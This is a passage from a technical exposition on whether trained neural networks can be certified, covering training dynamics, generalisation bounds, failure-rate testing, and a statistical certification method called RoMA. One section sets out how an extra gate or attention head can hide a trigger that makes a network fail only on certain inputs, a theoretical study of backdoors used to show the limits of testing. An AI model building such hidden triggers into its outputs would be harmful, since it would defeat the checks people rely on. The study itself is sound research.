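where |g| is the length of the gradient over the whole training set. This is the descent lemma. The bracket is positive when η is below 2/S, so each such step must lower the loss until the gradient is zero.

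For the example network and the single example (1, 0.5), the sharpness is about 1.59 at the original weights and 2.14 after the step with a learning rate of 0.1. With S = 2.14, the lemma guarantees that the loss falls by at least 0.212, and it fell by 0.219. The starting sharpness alone is not enough to tell which learning rates are safe. If the sharpness stayed at 1.59 throughout the step, any rate below 1.26 would lower the loss. But rates between about 0.63 and 1.26 raise it, because the sharpness grows along the step, reaching about 13 when the rate is 1.

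The loss cannot go below zero, so if every step satisfies the condition, the total decrease in loss is at most the starting loss. The gradient must therefore shrink towards zero, but this can happen at weights where the loss is still high. If all six weights of the example network were zero, every gradient would also be zero, because each is a product with a zero factor. The network would output 0 for the input (1, 0.5) however long training continued, and the loss would stay at 2.

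### Training at the edge of stability

Practical training seldom meets the condition. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks of many designs with the full gradient and measured the sharpness during training. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η. By the classical analysis, the weights should then have oscillated more and more widely, and at first they did. In one network with a learning rate of 0.01, the loss jumped about 215 steps after the sharpness passed 2/η, which was 200. But the sharpness then stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss fell over longer periods even though it went up and down from step to step. The researchers named this regime the edge of stability.

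They also estimated how many more steps training would need if it obeyed the condition. They trained a network called VGG to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set, and traced the path that training would follow with infinitely small steps. Along that path, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A learning rate that was safe throughout would have to be below 0.0009, and training would need at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

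The ordinary lemma treats the loss as a bowl of fixed curvature, and the explanation for the recovery lies in how the curvature itself varies. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an argument by Damian and others. Suppose the weights are oscillating around a point w and are currently a distance x away from it, in the direction u of greatest curvature. The gradient there is approximately

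gradient at w + x × S × u + ½x² × (gradient of S)

The middle term changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The last term has the same sign on both sides because x is squared. Each update subtracts this term, which moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and the effect gets stronger as the oscillation grows. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness can start to rise again.

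A network with two weights shows one such cycle. Let y = v·ReLU(w·x), with the single training example x = 1 and target 1. Any positive weights with v·w = 1 fit it exactly, and the sharpness there is v² + w². With a learning rate of 0.5, the limit 2/η is 4, so the setting w = 2, v = 0.5 is slightly too sharp, at 4.25. If training starts nearby, at w = 2 and v = 0.55, the output is 1.1. The error then alternates in sign and grows in size from 0.1 to about 0.2 in eleven steps, after which it shrinks. It shrinks because each step multiplies w² − v² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error. While there is an error, this brings the weights closer to equal, which lowers the sharpness for a given product. All the exact fits compute the same function, so the learning rate has only determined which of these weight settings training reaches.

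In larger networks the sharpness usually keeps pressing upwards, for reasons nobody has fully explained, and the cycle repeats. Cohen, Damian and their co-authors averaged over the oscillations to obtain a smooth path, the central flow:

dw/dt = −η × [gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of S]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation, set to the value that holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η when the sharpness would otherwise rise. The loss falls steadily along this path, and the visible ups and downs come from the oscillation around it. The central flow closely predicted the long-term course of training in several practical designs, although its derivation was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived it as the formal limit of gradient descent, assuming the loss is shaped like a sharp valley. A variant in *Edge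 Flow* (2026) also reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η before settling.

Language models are usually trained with small batches and methods such as AdamW, unlike the networks in these experiments. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, searched for the smallest learning rate that would make the loss rise at the next step, which takes five or six forward passes and avoids computing the Hessian. They found that sharpness kept rising as models with up to 7 billion weights were trained. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 saved states from over 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million weights. At each state, they replaced the loss with a simple approximation with fixed curvature and simulated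 training on it at several learning rates. The simulation often stayed bounded at the learning rate actually used but diverged at a slightly higher one.

The edge of stability was common in these runs, but it disappeared when developers lowered the learning rate far enough towards the end of training, or when the batches were small. Training that exceeded the threshold by too much ended with a higher loss, as happened at a peak learning rate of 0.04, about ten times what the approximation allowed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that, with the Muon optimizer, a suitably redefined sharpness still levels off but no longer determines whether the loss rises or falls.

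Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout training, meaning that the loss bends downwards in some directions. The example network has one such direction, with a curvature of about −1.12 at its original weights. An approximation that treats the curvature as fixed therefore predicts that the loss will fall without limit at any learning rate, which is impossible.

The convergence theorem therefore rarely applies to training runs in practice, and the central flow gives predictions but no guarantee for any particular run. This matters less for certification than it might seem, because anyone with the data can compute a frozen network's training loss instead of predicting it.

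### Why large networks can fit anything

The training loss is often close to zero. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and ResNet-18, a common network for it, has more than 11 million weights, or over 200 per image. Each image adds one constraint on the weights, so there are far more weights than constraints.

A construction with ReLU units makes this precise. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are any three numbers, say 5, 0 and 7. Use three hidden units:

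h1 = ReLU(x − 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(x − 1.5)

h3 = ReLU(x − 2.5)

At x = 1 only h1 is active, so its outgoing weight can be set to give 5. At x = 2, h2 is also active, and its outgoing weight can be set to bring the output to 0 without changing the output at x = 1. The weight out of h3 can then be set to match the target at x = 3. The result is y = 10·h1 − 30·h2 + 54·h3, which fits all three targets exactly. The same method works for n examples with d inputs each, if we first combine each example's inputs into a single number that differs from example to example. It needs 2n + d adjustable numbers.

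The construction proves that suitable weights exist but not that gradient descent finds them. Other proofs show that it does when the network is extremely wide. Each weight in such a network moves so little that the output is almost a straight-line function of the weights. Fitting the examples is then like solving a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, and training cannot get stuck at weights that fit poorly. Cohen and colleagues point out that the proofs in which the loss falls at every step cannot apply at practical learning rates.

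A network that fits its training examples exactly can be badly wrong on other inputs. The three-unit network drops to −10 between x = 2, where the target is 0, and x = 3, where it is 7. The six-weight network can fail in the same way. If the weight out of h1 becomes 0 and the weight out of h2 becomes 4, the network computes 4·ReLU(x1 − x2). That gives the correct outputs for both training examples, 2 for (1, 0.5) and 0 for (0, 1), so the training loss is zero despite the large error in the weights. For (1, 0) the network gives 4, whereas the rule gives 2, and for (1, 1) the network gives 0.

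Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a full-size network in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one of the ten classes chosen at random, so the labels could only be memorized. A network with about 1.6 million weights still gave the assigned label for 100% of the training images. On test images it was right about 10% of the time, as often as guessing. When trained in the same way on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images and about 86% on the test images.

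Training accuracy, network design and training procedure were the same in both cases. A guarantee based only on these three things therefore cannot distinguish a network that has learned to recognise objects from one that has memorised a random list.

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with correct labels rather than random ones. They trained networks on photographs of house numbers and added a term to the loss that pushed apart the hidden-layer outputs of images showing the same digit. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing.

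### Bounds on the error for new inputs

A guarantee about new inputs must account for how the weights were chosen. If someone had fixed a network before seeing the examples, its error rate on them would be a fair estimate of its error rate on other inputs from the same source. With 50,000 examples, one could say with 99% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.7 percentage points higher than the estimate. But training selects weights because they do well on these examples, which makes the estimate too low. A generalisation bound adds an allowance for this, giving a limit that the true error rate stays below with a stated confidence.

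The simplest allowance counts the networks that training could have chosen. For N possible networks, the amount to add to the training error is

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 11 million weights of 32 bits each, N is 2 to the power of 352 million. For CIFAR-10, the formula then guarantees an error rate of at most about 5,000%. Such a bound is true but useless, and researchers call it vacuous. To bring the allowance down to 10 percentage points, one would have to be able to describe the chosen network in about 1,400 bits.

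PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count with a measure of how far training has moved the weights, relative to how precisely they need to be set. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution, for instance the trained weights with random jitter added. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version, which for error rates reads as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

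true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

- P, the prior, is a distribution over weights that one must choose without looking at the n examples.
- Q, the posterior, is the distribution after training. It may depend on the examples in any way.
- Both error rates are averages over networks drawn from Q. The true error is the rate on new inputs from the source of the examples, and the training error is the rate on the examples themselves.
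- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. It is zero if training has changed nothing.
- The logarithm is the price of confidence and is usually small. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 it is about 10.7.

If P is centred on weights w₀ and Q on the trained weights w, both with random jitter of typical size σ on every weight, the divergence is

KL = |w − w₀|² / (2σ²)

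where |w − w₀| is the distance that the weights have moved. Suppose this distance is 10 and the jitter is 0.1. The divergence is then 5,000, and with 50,000 examples the allowance is about 22 percentage points. With jitter of 0.2 the divergence is 1,250 and the allowance is about 11 points. One cannot simply choose a large σ, because jitter also damages the network and so raises its training error. The best bounds go to networks whose weights can all be somewhat wrong at once without much effect on the output.

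The bound therefore depends on how well the network tolerates small random errors in its weights. It does not cover a single large change, such as a flipped sign. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, describe how to extend the bound to the network without jitter. At least half of the random jitters must change no output score by more than a quarter of a chosen margin, for all permitted inputs. The training error must then also count as errors any correct answers that won by less than the margin.

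Trained networks don't always tolerate much noise in their weights. When Göring and colleagues added random noise of size 0.01 to every weight of a ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%, compared with about 95% for ResNet-18s without noise in the same study. Most of the damage occurred in the last layer. When the researchers ignored that layer and gave each image the most common label among the examples with the most similar hidden-layer outputs, accuracy under the same noise was 84%.

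Another weakness is that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the divergence without changing the function. If P is centred on zero and the jitter is 0.1, the divergence for the original six weights is 187.5. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it raises the divergence to 225, and a factor of 100 would raise it to about 250,000. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) search for the scaling that gives the smallest divergence. In their experiments, the divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

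### Guaranteed and measured errors

Bounds for neural networks have improved greatly since 2017. The table compares guaranteed error rates with those measured on test images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The figures up to 2022 are as Göring and colleagues report them.

| Data | Bound | What it covers | Measured error | Guaranteed error |
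|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | Network with random jitter | about 2.5% | about 17% |
| MNIST | Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | Compressed network | about 1% | about 46% |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | Network with random jitter | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| MNIST | Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Ordinary network | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| MNIST | Bazinet and colleagues, random subset | Ordinary network | 0.5% | 1.8% |
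| MNIST | Göring and colleagues | Ordinary network | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Compressed network | not given | about 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Ordinary network | 5.8% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues, random subset | Ordinary network | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | Ordinary network | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Compressed network | not given | 94.6% |
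| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues | Ordinary network | 19.4% | 44.6% |

The older bounds cover a network that developers have altered, by adding jitter or compressing it, whereas the 2026 results cover the network they would normally use. For comparison, Bazinet and colleagues applied an older kind of bound, based on the size of the weights, to the same CIFAR-10 network. It gave an upper limit on the error rate of 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

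Their own method trains a second network, a stand-in of a kind for which good bounds exist, then counts how often the two networks disagree on fresh images, which need no labels. The original network can be wrong only where the stand-in is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of the stand-in's error rate and the disagreement rate. In the PAC-Bayes version for CIFAR-10, the stand-in's error rate was guaranteed to be at most 14.0%, and allowing for disagreement raised the limit for the original network to 28.1%. Even the 14.0% relied on first training the stand-in on 60% or 70% of the training images and centring the prior on the result, so that the weights had little distance left to move. The bound then used only the remaining images.

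Their best result depends less on the theory of weights than on testing. For the "random subset" rows, the researchers trained the stand-in on a random part of the training images and measured its error on the rest. Those remaining images played no part in choosing its weights, so the bound did not have to account for that choice.

Göring and colleagues also rely on examples that a network has not seen. They train five extra networks, each without a different fifth of the training images. They classify the omitted images by similarity of hidden-layer outputs, as in the noise experiment, and record how often the result is wrong and how often it differs from the extra network's answer. They use unlabelled test images to measure how often the extra network's answer differs from that of the network trained on all the training images. The guarantee is the sum of these three rates, each with a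 margin for chance. The number of weights does not enter the calculation. Two versions of an image model called DINOv2, with 304 million and 1.1 billion weights, gave nearly the same guarantee on the ImageNet collection of photographs, 23.1% and 23.5%.

The method does not always give a useful guarantee. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, it guaranteed only that the error was at most 99.3%, while the measured error was 37.1%.

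Error bounds that rely mainly on the weights and the training set remain well above the measured error on tasks harder than recognising handwritten digits. The tighter bounds are tight in large part because they use images withheld from some part of training. A developer who can set aside labelled examples will usually get a tighter estimate, with less work, from an ordinary held-out test set.

### Whether a better theory is coming

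Researchers disagree about how far theory can go. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that it can go far, and call the emerging field "learning mechanics". The central flow supports this view because it numerically predicts the course of training in real networks. But it predicts the path of the weights and the training loss, which even a network that memorises random labels has. A theory useful for certification would have to predict the error on new inputs.

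In a 2025 position paper, *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis argue that small changes in training that hardly affect a network's performance can considerably change many existing measures. Rescaling also affects PAC-Bayes bounds, a related problem that is easy to verify by hand. Bazinet and colleagues note that measures based on the size of the weights are sometimes negatively correlated with performance on new inputs. Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed for another measure, sharpness, which is based on the theory that flatter solutions do better.

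A fragile bound is still valid if its conditions hold, so a guaranteed error of 28% is an upper limit however the weights are scaled. But a bound of 28% does not show that a network is better than one with a bound of 40%, because the difference may come from how the weights are scaled.

The two positions are compatible. Zhang and Louis also co-wrote *Escaping Parameter Space*, which avoids measuring weights altogether. The paper leaves open why training produces hidden layers in which similar images lie close together, and suggests learning mechanics as a way to find out. For a network that needs approval now, the sceptics' point matters more, because no existing theory predicts its error on new inputs closely enough to replace measuring it.

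### The assumption about new inputs

All these bounds assume that the training examples and the new inputs are independent draws from the same source. Collecting more examples does not remove this assumption, and a large collection may contain fewer independent examples than it seems to. Developers may learn little more about other runways from a thousand consecutive frames of one landing video than from a single frame.

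The example network shows how much a guarantee depends on the source of the inputs. A bound computed from a million examples in which x2 is three times x1, where the network happens to be right, could correctly guarantee an error rate close to zero for further inputs of that kind. The guarantee would not hold for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, most of which the network gets wrong, and nothing in the training data or the bound would show this.

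A guarantee for another source generally requires examples from that source. Göring and colleagues also certified classifiers on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs in the same classes as ImageNet. They used the same DINOv2 features but took labelled images from ImageNet-V2, both to serve as examples for comparison and to measure the errors. The guaranteed error for the 304-million-weight version was 43.0%, compared with 23.1% on ImageNet, although having fewer images for comparison may explain part of the difference.

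Even for inputs from the same source as the training examples, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. A network can meet a 12.4% limit on its CIFAR-10 error rate and still misclassify every picture of some rare kind, if those pictures make up a small enough share of the total.

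## What testing can establish about a trained network

The most direct way to estimate a frozen network's error rate is to count its mistakes on a held-out test set. The estimate's reliability depends on the number of tests and the source of the test inputs but, unlike that of bounds from training data, not on the number of weights or how training chose them. A few thousand tests can measure the rate of a common failure, but no realistic number can show that a failure is as rare as the limits for aircraft require.

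### Estimating an error rate

Suppose a network is wrong on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use. Testers draw n inputs independently from the same source and find that it is wrong on a share p̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that p̂ is far from p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To prove the bound, let X₁ to Xₙ be 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and let s be any positive number. Whenever p̂ is at least ε above p, the quantity e^(s(X₁ + … + Xₙ − np − nε)) is at least 1, so the probability of this event cannot exceed the quantity's average. Because the tests are independent, the average is e^(−snε) times n equal factors, one per test. Hoeffding showed that no factor can exceed e^(s²/8), so the probability is at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). This limit is lowest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).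 The same limit holds for p̂ falling at least ε below p, and adding the two limits gives the 2 in front.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 10,000 tests, ε is 0.0136, so the measured rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many tests, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.8 million.

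The inequality assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the network. It also applies only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs. The error rate of the six-weight example network can be 87% or zero, depending on the source.

### When no test fails

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, which makes it loose when errors are rare. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it limits the true rate only to about 1.2%. A direct calculation does much better. A network with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can reject, at 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 0.05. At the boundary,

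n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 tests the limit is 0.03%, one fortieth of Hoeffding's figure.

If a system runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Testers therefore need about 3/λ hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. The usual limit for the most critical systems on airliners is one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. If one failure occurred, testers would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

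### One failure in a billion hours

The limit is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the limit would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a slightly stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

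A trained network is easier to copy than a flight computer, and it may run much faster than real time. At ten inputs per second, Butler and Finelli's requirement allows about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, so the zero-failure rule requires about 10¹⁵ tests. A computer that ran a small network a billion times a second would finish in under two weeks. The testers would still need 10¹⁵ independent inputs that represent real flights, and the right answer to each. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than computing it. For a task such as finding runways in camera images, a person may have to supply the answers.

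Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether testing could be reduced by correcting faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program they analysed, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first correction and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each further improvement requires more testing. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

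Networks pose a further difficulty because correcting a fault by more training changes many weights at once. Strictly speaking, any tests the network passed before that training are then evidence about a different network.

The other way is to let several separately developed versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, two of them fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². But versions written by different people do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that a single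 system is equally reliable.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in a million of lasting 10⁹ hours. An observer with good prior reason to trust the system could be more confident, but that reason would also need evidence. If a development method has produced sufficiently reliable systems in ten cases out of ten, a similar calculation gives a probability of 11/12 that it will do so again. Combining such a record with failure-free tests helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the combined evidence still falls far short of establishing the required reliability.

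Manufacturers nevertheless claim such low probabilities, usually based on long and expensive analyses. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini described these analyses as "so often wrong" and asked what regulators, insurers and users should make of that.

### Test miles for driverless cars

Cars have to meet a less demanding standard, because human drivers fail much more often than aircraft systems. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to support three different claims at 95% confidence:

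| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

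The top row uses the zero-failure rule. The bottom row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving alone to show, before selling the cars, that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

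Waymo's robotaxis have since come close to 275 million miles, the smallest of the figures for deaths, though they did so while carrying passengers rather than beforehand. They had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). But the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The human rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, and counting this one in the same way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give separate statistics for fatal crashes.

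The figures for ordinary crashes are much firmer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of US car insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Chance can hardly explain a difference this large over that many miles.

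More miles would not settle whether the comparison is fair. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the difference mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Local results can also differ from the average. In Austin, the insurers' institute found a crash rate 4% higher for the robotaxis than for human drivers. The figures also describe whole cars, including their sensors and conventional software, so they do not give the error rate of any one network.

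### Examples that rule out every wrong network

A limit on the failure rate still allows some failures. Testers could show that a network is right on every input in a finite set by trying each one, but there may be far too many. They might need to try fewer if they knew what kinds of function the network could be computing.

If the only candidate functions are straight lines, y = ax + b, two examples with different values of x determine the line. If a candidate may also contain one ReLU unit, which adds a term c·ReLU(x − d), no finite number of examples is enough, because the added term could be zero up to the largest x tested and nonzero beyond it. This is true even when the intended function is a straight line, because the examples must now also exclude wrong functions that contain the ReLU term.

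In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) studied the same effect for a finite set of possible inputs. They define a certificate as a set of labelled examples such that any candidate matching the intended function on those examples matches it on every input. The size of the smallest certificate depends on the intended function and the class of candidates.

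Their sharpest result concerns circuits of threshold gates. Each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, like the output unit of the perceptron. The circuit has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and at least two layers of gates. Suppose that some circuit with s gates computes the intended function, and that the candidates may have one gate more. The argument that certificates must then be large has four steps:

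1. Choose t of the n inputs. They can show 2^t different patterns, and each pattern defines a trigger block, which contains all the inputs to the circuit that show it.
2. For any one pattern, use the extra gate to detect its block. For the pattern 1, 0, 1, the gate computes x1 − x2 + x3 and fires if the result is at least 2, which only this pattern achieves.
3. Connect the detector to the output gate with a weight large enough to outweigh everything else. Inside the block, the output is now a constant, chosen so that it is wrong for at least half of the block's inputs. Outside the block, the detector is silent and the circuit works as before.
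4. Repeat this for every pattern. The result is 2^t faulty circuits, each wrong only in its own block. The blocks do not overlap, so one labelled example can expose at most one faulty circuit, and a certificate needs at least 2^t examples.

Since t can be as large as n, the certificate may have to contain every possible input. In an example from Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, the intended function outputs 1 if exactly one of the n input bits is on or if all of them are, and two gates can compute it. If no candidate has more than two gates, the smallest certificate contains all the inputs in which none, one, two, all but one or all of the bits are on. With 20 bits, that is 232 inputs. If candidates may have three gates, the smallest certificate for 20 bits contains all 1,048,576 possible inputs.

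The researchers proved a similar result for a simplified transformer. One more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers at each position are enough to hide a trigger. An attention head is a component that lets one position in the input draw on others. Practical networks have far more spare capacity than this, often millions more weights than the task needs.

Certificates still have to be exponentially large if the network is allowed a number of errors that grows only polynomially with n. Much smaller certificates exist if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, but with 64-bit inputs, a tolerance of 0.01% allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ errors.

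The theorem counts every function the weights could represent, but training may never produce most of the faulty ones. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether this makes certification easier in practice. The theorem also assumes that testers see only inputs and outputs, whereas anyone who can read the weights may be able to prove the network correct without examples.

### Transformers that passed every check

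To find out what training does produce, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers, with about 205,000 weights each, to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. During training, the networks also received the correct carries and intermediate sums, which gave them a better chance of learning the actual addition procedure.

For each pair of numbers, the researchers tested the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped. They accepted a network only if it made no error on two sets of checks, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. For 10-bit numbers, each set covered 20,000 pairs, or 240,000 examples. The researchers then ran the accepted networks on a held-out quarter of all possible pairs:

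| Length of the numbers | Networks accepted | Networks with errors on the held-out test | Median errors per faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 150 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 150 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 150 | 44 | 15.5 |

These errors are consistent with the earlier checks. By the zero-failure rule, a network that makes no errors on 20,000 pairs should be wrong on at most 0.015% of pairs, or about 39 of the 262,144 held-out pairs of 10-bit numbers. The worst of the ten faulty networks made 29 errors. The rule applies only roughly here, because the researchers repeated the checks every 500 training steps until a network passed. The checks therefore supported an accurate claim about the error rate, but they could not show that the networks had learned to add without error.

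At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks made an error on the same held-out example, so ten well-chosen examples are the fewest that would expose them all. But choosing those examples requires knowing where the errors are. Testers who drew examples at random would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 in the held-out set to have a 95% chance of exposing all ten networks. This number is high because some of the networks had very few errors. If a network has only one error, the chance of finding it equals the share of the held-out set drawn.

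The researchers also tried a more targeted search, limited to the correct sums and to flips in the three highest bits. These cases made up a third of the test set. At 10 bits, they included 90% of the cases where errors occurred. At 12 bits, they included 80%, but one faulty network made no errors on any of them, so this search could not have exposed its fault.

The lack of overlap between the networks' failures makes certification harder but would help a voting system. At 10 bits, no two of the 150 accepted networks failed on the same held-out example, so a majority vote among any three would have corrected every error in that set. This is better than the result Knight and Leveson got with human programmers. It does not show that failures are independent at rates too low to observe, which was Butler and Finelli's objection to relying on votes.

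### A case for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that if exact correctness is unattainable, a regulator could settle for a limit on the failure rate. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the network stays within the limit. Testers would not need access to the weights, the network could be any size, and others could repeat the test to challenge the result.

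The sampling method is RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. For a classifier and one input that it gets right, RoMA works as follows:

1. Generate many randomly disturbed versions of the input, none further from the original than the permitted range.
2. Run the network on each and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class.
3. Use the Anderson–Darling test, a standard statistical check, to see whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a formula called the Box–Cox transformation and check again.
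4. From the mean and spread of the scores, calculate how often a score on that bell curve would exceed a chosen threshold. This is the estimated probability that a random disturbance causes a failure.

The last step means the method needs far fewer tests than counting failures does. Suppose 1,000 disturbed images give scores with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a normal curve, the probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion. Counting failures in the same 1,000 tests could show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

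The step from 0.3% to one in a billion depends on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape where there are no observations. Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 falls in a narrow region where the network gives wrong answers with high confidence. A sample of 1,000 misses that region about 90% of the time. The scores in the sample still look normal, so RoMA would give a probability of one in a billion when the true probability is one in 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss such a region and that the method would then certify an unsafe system.

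Comparisons with exact results support RoMA. For networks of 300 neurons from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, another algorithm can calculate the true failure probability by dividing up the whole input space. RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes. The exact calculation took hours, and on slightly larger networks it had not finished after 24 hours.

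When the disturbance is a random typing error, a language model's scores often fail the Anderson–Darling test for normality, even after rescaling. The formal guarantee, which assumes normality, then no longer applies, but the estimates can still be close. In two cases where researchers could check every possible disturbance, RoMA estimated the share of harmless ones at 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true shares were 94.61% and 93.84%.

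In the second case, RoMA's estimate of the failure rate was 0.1 percentage points too low. That error hardly matters when the limit is several per cent, but it is a million times the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹. Neither comparison therefore tests the method at very low probabilities, where its estimates depend most on the bell curve.

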